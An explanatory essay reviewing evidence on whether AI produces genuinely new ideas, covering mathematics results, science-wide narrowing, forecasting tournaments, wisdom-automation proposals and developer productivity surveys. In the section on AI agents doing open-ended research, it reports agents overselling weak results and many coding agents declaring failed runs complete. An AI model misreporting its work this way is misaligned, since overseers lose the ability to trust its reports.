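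People recombine ideas too. The mathematician Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that mathematicians are commonly said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse. One of his own is to replace a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He found that two of the solutions OpenAI released in October use this trick on problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

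A mathematician who knows 50 techniques can combine them in 1,225 pairs, while a model that can apply 1,000 has 499,500 possible pairs. The pair that solves a problem may come from two fields whose experts never meet. Even if models can only recombine existing techniques, they could produce results that people would not have reached in any realistic amount of time.

### A counterexample in five pages

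When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. Similarly, every linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates keeps at least one line in place, though it may stretch or shrink it. That line is an invariant subspace, meaning that the transformation never moves a point out of it. Hilbert space can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

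Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts the history of the invariant subspace problem. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, but the question remained open for Hilbert spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes, then withdrew it when a gap was found. In 2023 Enflo posted a paper also claiming that the answer was yes.

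On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator and proves it has no invariant subspace. The operator is the limit of a sequence. Each member of the sequence extends an operator on a finite-dimensional space that sends every vector to zero when applied enough times, and these spaces grow along the sequence. The proof assumes that the limit has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

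Claude found the proof on 14 November. Nine days earlier, it had read a construction from an OpenAI result about an easier question. OpenAI's construction keeps its blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. A projection *P* maps the whole space onto part of it, and it commutes with an operator *T* if applying them in either order gives the same result, so that *T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*) for every point *x*. *T* therefore never moves a point out of the part that *P* projects onto. That part is an invariant subspace, so OpenAI's construction could not have answered the harder question as it stood. Claude instead linked copies of the same block by small perturbations.

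*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three independent proof checkers accepted the Lean version, and that the statement in that version is indeed about Hilbert spaces. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough for human readers.

The result fits Schneier's description well, since it is a counterexample that adapts a known construction. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that models will never make a breakthrough, because specialists had worked on the problem for decades and several had announced the opposite answer.

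A defender of *Mean Articulation Machines* could reply that a real breakthrough has to overturn a whole theory, as Einstein's did. That reply would make the paper's claim hard to test, except perhaps with models trained only on old knowledge, because *Mean Articulation Machines* acknowledges that no benchmark measures this ability. The Riemann hypothesis proof may also contain the kind of new theory that Schneier and his co-author had not yet seen, if mathematicians can use its methods elsewhere.

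### Record curves from a technique of 2006

In another part of mathematics, the study of elliptic curves, AI has so far mostly produced more results of a familiar kind. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*<sup>3</sup> − 2. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. The line that just touches the curve at that point meets it again at *x* = 129/100, which gives another solution in fractions. Drawing more lines like this produces every such solution from the first one, so the curve has rank 1. A curve that needs two independent starting solutions has rank 2, and so on. Nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

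In 2006 Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the record stood for 18 years, until Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29. In August 2026, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude took days to do a search that had taken mathematicians years. By November, people using AI had searched roughly ten billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32. Andrej Dujella's page *Rank ≥ 32* lists one of them.

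All the new records use a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a special surface in the right way. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected some unpublished method to produce a stream of new records, but he now sees "not even a hint" that anyone has such a method.

This is what the first worry predicts, but it is weak evidence of a limit specific to AI, because people hadn't found a better method in those 20 years either. Besides records, the search has also produced new surfaces. Elkies's surface was the only useful one for a long time, but Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist prominent in the AI search, has found several others since August that work about as well.

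### One researcher's range and a whole field's

AI help can give each person more ideas to choose from while reducing the number of different ideas across a group. Suppose a hundred history students are choosing dissertation topics. Without AI, each thinks of three, and because they have read different books, the class comes up with about 200 different topics. With a chatbot, each student considers ten, but the chatbot suggests much the same topics to everyone, so the class considers only 30 in total.

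The largest study of this kind of effect is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), which Nature published in 2026. They analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. To find the papers that used AI, they trained the language model BERT on titles and abstracts, starting with examples from AI journals and conferences. When tested against experts' labels for 1,320 papers, the model scored 0.875 on a measure that reaches 1 only if a classifier finds every AI paper and flags no others. It flagged 310,957 papers in the full set, or 0.75 per cent.

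Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers each year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. To measure breadth, they calculated the diameter of batches of points. The typical batch of AI papers was 4.63 per cent narrower than the typical batch of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers gathered around popular results without building much on each other's work.

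The most likely reason is that AI needs data. A geologist might be choosing between studying earthquakes and studying how the first continents formed. AI can learn from millions of recorded tremors, but few rocks survive from the time of the first continents, so it would help her much more with earthquakes. If she wants to publish quickly, that is a good reason to choose them. Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI disproportionately on topics with abundant data. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost none of this pattern.

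The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. If AI users write extra papers about earthquakes while everyone else carries on as before, science still covers as many subjects. The range shrinks only if people give up other subjects to do this work. Hao and colleagues also say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

The study mostly covers the years before chatbots, though the early figures for 2023 onwards look similar. It would count a biologist who talks through her ideas with a chatbot as not using AI if she didn't mention this in her paper's title or abstract.

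*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) seems to contradict this study, but both can be right. It finds that research using AI scores higher on both of its measures of novelty, one of which is based on new combinations of existing knowledge, though the effect depends heavily on how researchers use AI. Individual papers can become more novel while research as a whole becomes more uniform, just as fifty restaurants' menus become more alike if they all add miso caramel in the same year, even though the dish is new to each menu.

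After AlphaGo, professional Go players tried more new moves but also copied the same corner sequences. The copying did no obvious harm. Go players can test a popular idea by playing it, but researchers who all adopt the same idea may take years to learn whether it is good.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

If people use AI to produce more ideas, they also have to pick out the good ones. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts can do this by reading. They used ideas from an earlier study in which experts and an AI system proposed research projects about language models. The system, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament (summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). Experts who did not know where the ideas came from rated the AI's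 as more novel than the people's.

Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and gave each of them one of the ideas at random, 19 by people and 24 by the AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their project and wrote a short paper about it. Another group of experts reviewed the results, again without knowing whose idea it was. The average scores, out of ten, were as follows:

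| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the people's ideas on every measure. The AI's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

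An idea can be expected to look less effective after someone has tried it. The fall in novelty is more surprising, because the researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. If the first reviewers had been rating the novelty of the method itself, the score should have stayed about the same, as it did for the people's ideas. Some of the novelty they saw may have come from how the proposals were written.

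The model dates from 2024, and a current one might do better. But the experiment also suggests that a study may overestimate how many new ideas people are getting from AI if it only asks experts to read and rate the AI's ideas.

Using models to judge ideas may not help. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), which compares the overall spread of models' ideas with that of published research, cites evidence that models reviewing papers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty. *Mean Articulation Machines* cites a study in which algorithms matched or beat angel investors on average but missed the extreme successes. A research funder that relied on such a judge might back fewer bad projects but also miss a project that would have changed the field.

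### Ways to widen the search

One remedy is to use several different models, which brings in answers that a single model would miss. But in the AI safety test described earlier, no way of combining two models beat the better one alone, so variety was of little use without a way to recognise the right answer. The test measured accuracy on set questions, not the range of ideas a field explores.

Another remedy is to search deliberately for unlikely ideas. Si and colleagues' system generated thousands of ideas and discarded the repeats. The ideas it kept impressed readers more than they impressed reviewers of the finished projects. The approach has worked better where a computer can check the result. Li's search for surfaces other than Elkies's succeeded, as did OpenAI's two-sided search on Navier–Stokes.

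These searches all began with a question that people had already asked. In *Can AI Prompt Us to Ask New Questions?* (2026), the historian Cohen gives "How long is the coast of Britain?" as an example of a more original question. In 1967 the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot pointed out that the answer depends on the length of the ruler, because a shorter one follows more of the inlets, and this led to the geometry of fractals. Cohen doubts that a model trained on everything written before then would have come up with this question. The mathematician Nicholas Williams made a related point after OpenAI's October release, saying that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures are.

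Cohen suggests tools that would show researchers what they were not looking for. A library catalogue might list some items that an ordinary search would miss, or a program might read everything on a subject and report what nobody has studied. He has not tested either idea. A library could test the first by showing the extra items to a random half of its readers and comparing the range of subjects each half goes on to write about. Asking readers whether they found the items useful would show only whether each reader's own range had grown.

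## Strategy and philosophy, where answers are hard to check

Strategists and philosophers can't easily tell whether most of their new ideas are right. In mathematics, an AI company can train a model by rewarding right answers to many problems, and a computer can check every line of a proof the model finds. Neither method works for a question like whether rich countries should share the profits of mining asteroids.

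### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, describes philosophy as thinking through questions whose answers nobody can observe, and wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large errors. A plan can be smart but unwise if each step follows cleverly from the last but the whole no longer serves its original goal.

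Checking such a plan one step at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. In a proof, valid steps guarantee the conclusion, but the steps in a strategy are only likely to be right. If each of 20 steps has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36 per cent.

Strategists also get little feedback. If a government signs an arms treaty and no war follows for thirty years, its advisers still won't know whether the treaty prevented one.

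Experts may not agree on what a good answer looks like. Two philosophers can accept the same facts and disagree about whether it is wrong to break a promise in order to help a stranger. Reviewers in technical subjects disagree too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

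Cotton-Barratt therefore worries that AI may be able to produce smart plans before wise ones. The computer engineer Wei Dai has long had a similar worry about philosophy. People don't understand how they make philosophical progress, so they can't tell a developer exactly what to train for, and they have few agreed answers to use as examples.

The difficulty of checking answers is a reason to expect slower progress, but not to expect none. AI companies have used people's ratings to teach models to write well, although no program can check whether an essay is good. Ratings are riskier in philosophy, because they also reward bad arguments that people find convincing.

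### AI agents with an open-ended question

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. They cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues of whether AI agents could do AI research.

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that were still unpublished, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

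The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to the human authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small data sets they had made up or picked by hand, then presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. These reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of designing the better experiment they needed. So AI could often recognise that the work was poor, but the agents did not find a way to fix it.

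Other agents often do not report that they have failed. According to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), when ten models used the coding tool Claude Code, 641 of their 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

The reviewers in the six-day study knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. There were also only two papers. Repeating one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, which makes a fault specific to one model less likely. Because the study measured performance over a single summer, it can show a gap between engineering and open-ended research, but not whether that gap is growing. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

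### How well AI forecasts

Forecasting is the best place to see whether such a gap can close, because nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but anyone can check it later against what happened. The forecasting website Metaculus has run six tournaments that put a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, against ten professional human forecasters.

If the event in a yes-or-no question happens, the bots' score is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the bots' probability for the event and *h* is the humans'. If the humans' forecast was 60 per cent, the bots would score about −20 with a forecast of 49 per cent and about −0.3 with a forecast of 59.8 per cent.

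| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead has almost disappeared. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest difference, which implies the true difference could easily be six points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

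In the spring tournament, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI for research, so the bots may have matched professionals who were themselves augmented.

The results also bear on whether skills carry over from subjects where answers can be checked quickly. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan whether models might learn from games and code and then do well on tasks with less data. He agreed that this was something to watch for. In spring 2026, Metaculus tested two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned for longer made better forecasts in all eight cases. AI companies train models to reason largely on mathematics and code, so this is some evidence that the skill transfers, though all eight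 comparisons used the same questions.

A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, measures forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80 per cent for something that happens scores 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.04. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the best model 0.017 points behind superforecasters, or about a year's progress, and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

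Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. Good Judgment has an interest here because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but its objections are reasonable. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked mostly alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their accuracy. Some systems may also rely heavily on the betting-market prices they see. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

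Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market at predicting American interest rates. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put its chance at 100 per cent, compared with just over 90 per cent for the market and, for a time, below 90 per cent for the AI.

Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had demonstrably beaten the market prices they were given, and neither had the superforecasters' median. Those questions therefore can't show whether any human or machine has judgement that the market lacks.

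Most tournament questions also have answers within months. Metaculus, for example, asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Strategists often need answers about what will happen decades ahead. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked an AI system whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7 per cent, which took five minutes and cost $8. Another system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent.

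This agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong for the same reason. If infections have not halved by 2040, a forecast of 1 per cent will look just as good as one of 7 per cent. To tell which forecaster was better, someone would need perhaps a hundred comparable questions, and hardly any strategic question has that many. About seven of the hundred predicted events should happen if the higher figure is right, and about one if the lower figure is.

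### Proposals for wiser machines

When an answer can't be checked against real-world results in time, a developer needs another account of what good thinking is. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* summarises three attempts at such an account that won top prizes among 90 entries.

Rudolf Laine argues that much of wisdom is "amortised optimisation", which means using the results of past data and computation to solve a problem instead of searching for a solution on the spot. A cook who boils kidney beans hard because the recipe says so is using other people's experience, even if she doesn't know that undercooked beans are poisonous. A chemist who analysed the beans and worked out how to cook them would be optimising directly.

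Experience of this kind is less useful when the world changes quickly, so Laine expects its relative importance to fall as AI accelerates growth, though based on his model he does not expect it to vanish. AI might partly make up for the loss by simulating situations that nobody has lived through. He thinks it would be much harder for AI to help strategists who have the wrong paradigm. A simulation built on their mistaken assumptions would only give them more practice in applying those assumptions.

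David Manley, a philosopher who helped judge the competition, replied that following an inherited practice is only sometimes wise. People also inherit superstitions, and some ideas survive because they spread easily, not because they help anyone. Manley thinks wisdom lies in knowing when to trust the practice, which takes explicit reasoning. He also doubts that anyone should want an AI adviser whose deep insights nobody can trace. That doubt seems right for government strategy, where officials have to defend their decisions to people who don't share their instincts.

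Thane Ruthenis tries to make philosophy precise enough to automate. In this account, philosophers look for assumptions that divide reality into parts people can study separately. A good high-level description should make the details roughly independent of one another. For instance, once a physicist knows the temperature of the air in a room, measuring the speed of some molecules reveals almost nothing more about the speed of the others. A program with suitable data could test a proposed description this way.

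The judges liked the ambition but thought this captured only one thing philosophers do. Theoretical physicists look for such descriptions too. The test also wouldn't help much with a moral question, since two theories of fairness might divide the world in the same way and still disagree about who should get the money.

Chris Leong compares four ways to build a wise AI adviser:

- train it to imitate people whom the developer considers wise
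- train it directly, using human demonstrations and feedback
- work out what wisdom is and build the adviser on those principles
- have it offer a decision-maker many wise principles and anecdotes, in the hope that one helps

The first two need someone to decide who is wise or which advice is good, so they would pass on that person's mistakes. The third postpones building anything until somebody solves a very old problem. The fourth leaves the thinking to the person and is easy to try, though it sounds the least impressive. Leong also suggests that a "wisdom explosion" is possible, by analogy with an intelligence explosion. If wiser advisers helped people build still wiser ones, small early gains could grow. The same process could magnify an early error, because an adviser with slightly bad judgement would help choose its successor.

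Ozzie Gooen, who develops tools for forecasting and estimation, proposes "AI intellectuals", systems that analyse big strategic questions and earn trust through their track record. He thinks developers could build useful ones from existing models. He points out that AI has become good at parts of programming that no test can fully check, and that human intellectuals rarely face reliable tests either.

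To get around slow feedback, Gooen proposes that a system recommend a strategy now and that people agree to have the most trusted AI of, say, 2036 grade it. Forecasting systems then predict that grade today, and people can use the prediction as a rough measure of quality. This replaces a question that has no observable answer with one that will have an answer. But the forecasters would be predicting a future AI's judgment, which may be wrong. If today's systems and the future judge share a bias, a strategy with that bias will get a high predicted grade and later a high actual one.

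### A thousand scenarios about asteroid mining

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools that could help with strategy before anyone has solved these problems. One turns an ordinary question about the future into several precise ones and estimates the probabilities. Another simulates many possible futures, with models playing the main actors and a "game master" determining what follows from their choices. The third analyses public information about current events, so that someone reading a news story could click on a politician's statement and see several possible motives, with evidence for each.

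Suppose five people are advising a government on whether to push for a treaty on asteroid mining now or wait ten years, and they have AI build a thousand scenarios. In a traditional workshop, a dozen people might take two days to produce four. At that rate, a thousand would take 6,000 person-days and cost about $6 million at $1,000 each. A large government could afford this, so here AI mostly makes existing work faster and cheaper.

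The treaty collapses in 700 of the thousand scenarios. The team can't conclude that a real treaty has a 70 per cent chance of collapsing, because the number depends on the game master's assumptions. If the game master underestimates how often rival countries keep promises, it will do so in every run, and another 10,000 runs would make the figure more precise without correcting the error.

Three of the advisers want a treaty now and two want to wait. The AI reads their memos and lists twelve premises on which they differ, which a good interviewer could have done in a week or two. It then changes one premise at a time and asks fresh copies of the model which policy is better. Ten changes make little difference. The recommendation reverses when the AI changes the premise about whether any company will mine at a profit before 2040, or the one about whether countries without rockets would lose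 bargaining power by waiting.

This step could be new. A human expert remembers their earlier answer, so they can't consider a question afresh hundreds of times with small changes. Hundreds of different experts would also differ in their other opinions, and there may not be that many people who know enough about the subject. With copies of a model, the team can run a controlled experiment on an argument. That would be a qualitative gain by the feasibility test, provided the model's judgement is good enough for changes in its answers to be informative.

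The advisers can partly check this by asking whether their own views depend on the premise. If an adviser who wants to wait says she would switch sides if she expected profitable mining by 2040, the AI has found a real source of the disagreement. If she says it would make no difference, her view doesn't depend on that premise, though the model's analysis does. The work is augmentation only if the advisers do something like this rather than simply forward the model's recommendation, which would be automation.

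Next, the team looks for things it can check long before profits in 2040 are known, such as whether launch prices have halved by 2029 and whether a company has brought back a kilogram of rock by then. At the $8 that Alexander's forecast cost, 200 such forecasts would cost $1,600, or about $19,000 a year with monthly updates. Each forecast is ordinary work done faster. De Neufville argues that decision-makers have had little use for single probabilities because they need to know what would make an outcome more or less likely. Here the team would use the forecasts to see which of its two sides is gaining support from events.

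Some disagreement will remain. Even if all five advisers agreed on every forecast, they might still disagree about whether the first countries to reach an asteroid deserve most of the profits. AI could find inconsistencies in their views or suggest cases they hadn't considered, but no event in 2029 will settle the question.

It would also be hard to show that the scenarios are any good. Forethought suggests testing such tools on the past, using models trained on nothing written after a certain date. A model with a 1965 cutoff, for example, could simulate the negotiations that led to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A good result would be encouraging, but history has few comparable negotiations, and each happened only once. Forethought admits that none of the available checks can fully distinguish a scenario that captures how the world works from a merely coherent story.

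### Whether judgement can be trained

The team also has to decide which findings deserve a minister's attention. Many researchers would say that progress on strategy is limited by this kind of judgement, not by a shortage of ideas. The agents in the six-day study had plenty of time, money and ideas, but failed largely because they pursued the wrong ideas.

Producing more ideas can make the difficulty worse. Suppose AI writes a thousand memos and ten of them matter. A reviewer who judges each memo correctly 90 per cent of the time will keep nine of the ten that matter and 99 of the others, so only one in twelve of the memos kept will matter. Having a second, equally good reviewer check those memos would raise the share to nearly half, but only if the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which two copies of the same model probably wouldn't.

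One reply is that some of what people call judgement is a substitute for work they have no time to do. De Neufville now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he once thought. An experienced forecaster may estimate by feel how often governments fall after a scandal, while an AI system can look up every case. De Neufville says AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Part of a strategist's judgement may also be a substitute for research, though strategists have no past cases of civilisations governing superhuman AI to look up.

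People can also train judgement where they can score it. Forecasters have improved by comparing their predictions with what happened, and AI systems can practise on far more questions than any person. It is less clear how to score judgement about which ideas matter. A research organisation could give a model the projects it considered ten years ago and ask which ones proved important. But the projects it rejected never had a chance to become important, so the model might only learn the organisation's old preferences.

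Cotton-Barratt suggests a similar test for philosophy, in which models work on new questions while the testers hold back the answers. For example, in 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier persuaded most of his colleagues that a justified true belief is not always knowledge. A person might believe it is noon because a clock shows noon, and be right, even though the clock stopped at noon yesterday. Developers could check whether a model trained only on text from before 1963 would find such a case. This would test whether it can produce an argument that experts accept, which is probably the closest thing philosophy usually has to a right answer.

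Hardly any evidence of this kind exists yet. The six-day study was not blind, and the blind experiment by Si and colleagues concerned research on language models, where people could test each idea. In strategy, testing an idea may mean signing a treaty, and a government can't sign dozens to see which work.

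## What people say they can now do that they could not do before

Software developers took up AI early and use it every day, so they should notice if it lets them do anything new. A software company can ask thousands of them how AI has changed their jobs.

### Answers from 331 developers at Microsoft

In August 2026, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked developers at Microsoft whether AI lets them do anything at work that they couldn't do before and, if so, what. The developers answered in their own words and decided for themselves what counted as new.

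The researchers invited 4,000 randomly chosen developers, received 355 responses (8.9 per cent) and analysed 331 of them. Of these 331 developers, 89 per cent said AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit", and nobody said it didn't help at all. Developers who get little out of AI were probably less likely to reply, so the results may overstate how useful AI is to Microsoft's developers in general.

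AI also did much of the sorting. Three models from different companies read all the answers and proposed themes, and two of the researchers checked each theme against the answers it came from. Fresh copies of the models then labelled every answer, and a label counted if at least two of the three agreed on it. One researcher relabelled 50 answers without seeing the models' choices and mostly agreed with them (κ = 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This is good evidence that the labels follow the researchers' definitions, though other definitions might have divided the answers differently.

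| What developers described | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar work, done faster | 45.0% | Finishing a 90-page document in two days instead of two weeks |
| Work newly within reach | 36.9% | Building web pages without having learned the usual tools |
| Work created by AI itself | 12.4% | Managing a team of AI agents |
| No specific task | 5.7% | |

When asked what they could now do that they couldn't do before, the largest group of developers described doing the same things faster. One developer wrote, "I could do everything I currently do without AI". Even more developers might have mentioned speed if they had simply been asked how AI helps.

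### New to the developer but not to the world

Of the developers who can now take on work they had not done before, about two thirds had lacked the skill, knowledge or capacity for it. The others could have done it but had never started because it would have taken too much effort.

One developer had never had time to learn React, a toolkit for building web pages, and now contributes to a product's web interface. Another no longer depends on colleagues to query databases. Others write clearer English than they could alone, or solve problems without asking their boss for help. These abilities are new to the person, but Microsoft already employs plenty of people who have them. By the feasibility test these are quantitative gains, because a team without AI could have done the work by asking the right colleague.

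The test may underrate them. A developer who can work on both halves of a program might notice a problem that two specialists would miss because each sees only one half. Some answers also describe a change in how developers think. One used to commit to the first plausible approach and now investigates three or four before choosing. Another, who used to be biased towards their own solutions, now has AI write tests of their hypotheses. Both could have worked like this without AI, but slowly. As with Engelbart's architect, we don't know whether trying more designs led them to any they would never otherwise have found.

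AI has created new kinds of work, including directing agents, writing down what counts as a finished job, and building software for agents to use. This work passes the feasibility test in a fairly trivial way, since nobody could supervise AI agents before they existed. The value of supervising agents depends on what the agents produce. Some of the new work only deals with problems that AI has caused. For example, one developer is building a tool that splits up enormous code changes so that reviewers can follow them, because anyone can now generate a change affecting 90 files.

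Choudhuri and colleagues worry that some developers will become "hollow orchestrators", who keep their role but can no longer follow the work they approve. AI can write code that it can't reliably judge, so a developer has to judge it. If agents write more of the code each month while the developer only approves it, the developer has more code to judge but gets less practice at judging it. The developer still appears to be working with AI, but the work has gradually turned from augmentation into automation. One respondent feared that as their knowledge goes stale, "the chances that I miss something increase".

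This warning is based partly on earlier research into skill loss, and the survey didn't measure how many developers it already applies to. To avoid this outcome, Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that developers take time to understand an AI's solution and then write down what made it good, for instance as a test. Developers can then judge the next solution better, and the agent has a standard to meet.

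### Work that nobody would have done otherwise

A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. The *Claude at Work Survey* counted only work that no one would have done if Claude hadn't. Unlike the Microsoft question, it therefore excluded work a colleague would have done instead. Since staff used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, the new work made up roughly 16 per cent of everything they did.

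The 27 per cent figure is less precise than it looks, because respondents chose from five bands, starting with "0-20%". If Anthropic averaged the midpoints of the bands, someone who thought the answer was zero counted as 10 per cent, and the average of people's real estimates could be from 17 to 37 per cent. The survey also asked for respondents' names, so some may have been reluctant to tell their employer that its product had added nothing.

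The extra work included scaling up projects, writing tests and documentation, building interactive dashboards, and trying out ideas that weren't worth exploring by hand. Staff also fixed "papercuts", small annoyances such as badly organised code. These fixes made up 8.6 per cent of the tasks in Anthropic's records of how staff used its coding tool. Staff could have done nearly all of this without AI but had more important things to do. The survey therefore measured work that people *would* not have done otherwise, a much larger category than work they *could* not have done. One researcher came closer to doing something that was impossible before by running many copies of Claude at once on different approaches to the same problem, and compared this to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car.

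The Decoder's *Claude survey* reports on a newer and much larger Anthropic survey of 81,000 Claude users. Among those who described an effect on their productivity, 48 per cent named a wider range of skills as the main benefit and 40 per cent named speed. The order may differ from Microsoft's because professional developers already know how to write software. Building a website with Claude only saves a web designer time, but it gives a shopkeeper a new ability, though one that other people already have. The Decoder warns that the sample is heavily biased.

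### Speed uplift and value uplift

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how much AI helped them. At the median, they estimated that the tasks they did with AI would have taken 3 times as long without it, and that AI made their total work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question.

METR (2026) explained in an earlier note why the two can differ. Suppose a developer has ten hours to divide between writing documents and changing code. A document takes an hour with or without AI. A code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Without AI, she writes five documents and makes one code change, while with AI she does five of each.

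Her new work would have taken 30 hours without AI (5 × 1 + 5 × 5), so her speed uplift is 3. In METR's example, value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. The value of her work rises from √5 to √25, so her value uplift is only about 2.2.

The speed figure is higher because it assumes that, without AI, she would still have wanted five code changes. With 30 hours and no AI, she would have written 15 documents and made three code changes, which is worth more (√45, or about 6.7) than what she did with AI in ten hours (5). When AI makes one kind of task faster, people do more of it, including tasks that are barely worth doing. Speed uplift counts the full time those tasks would have taken without AI.

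Measuring uplift only on her old work leads to the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. With AI, she could do that work, five documents and one code change, in six hours instead of ten, an uplift of about 1.7. This figure leaves out what she gains by changing how she spends her day. Under some simplifying assumptions, value uplift always lies between the figure for the old work and the figure for the new.

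The gap between speed and value can be much wider. METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the working week making a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. That alone gives a speed uplift of 3.9 (0.9 + 30 × 0.1), even if hardly anyone visits the website. METR expected many such cases and was surprised that the survey didn't find a larger gap.

### Why METR distrusts these answers

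People can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers still believed that AI had sped them up, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

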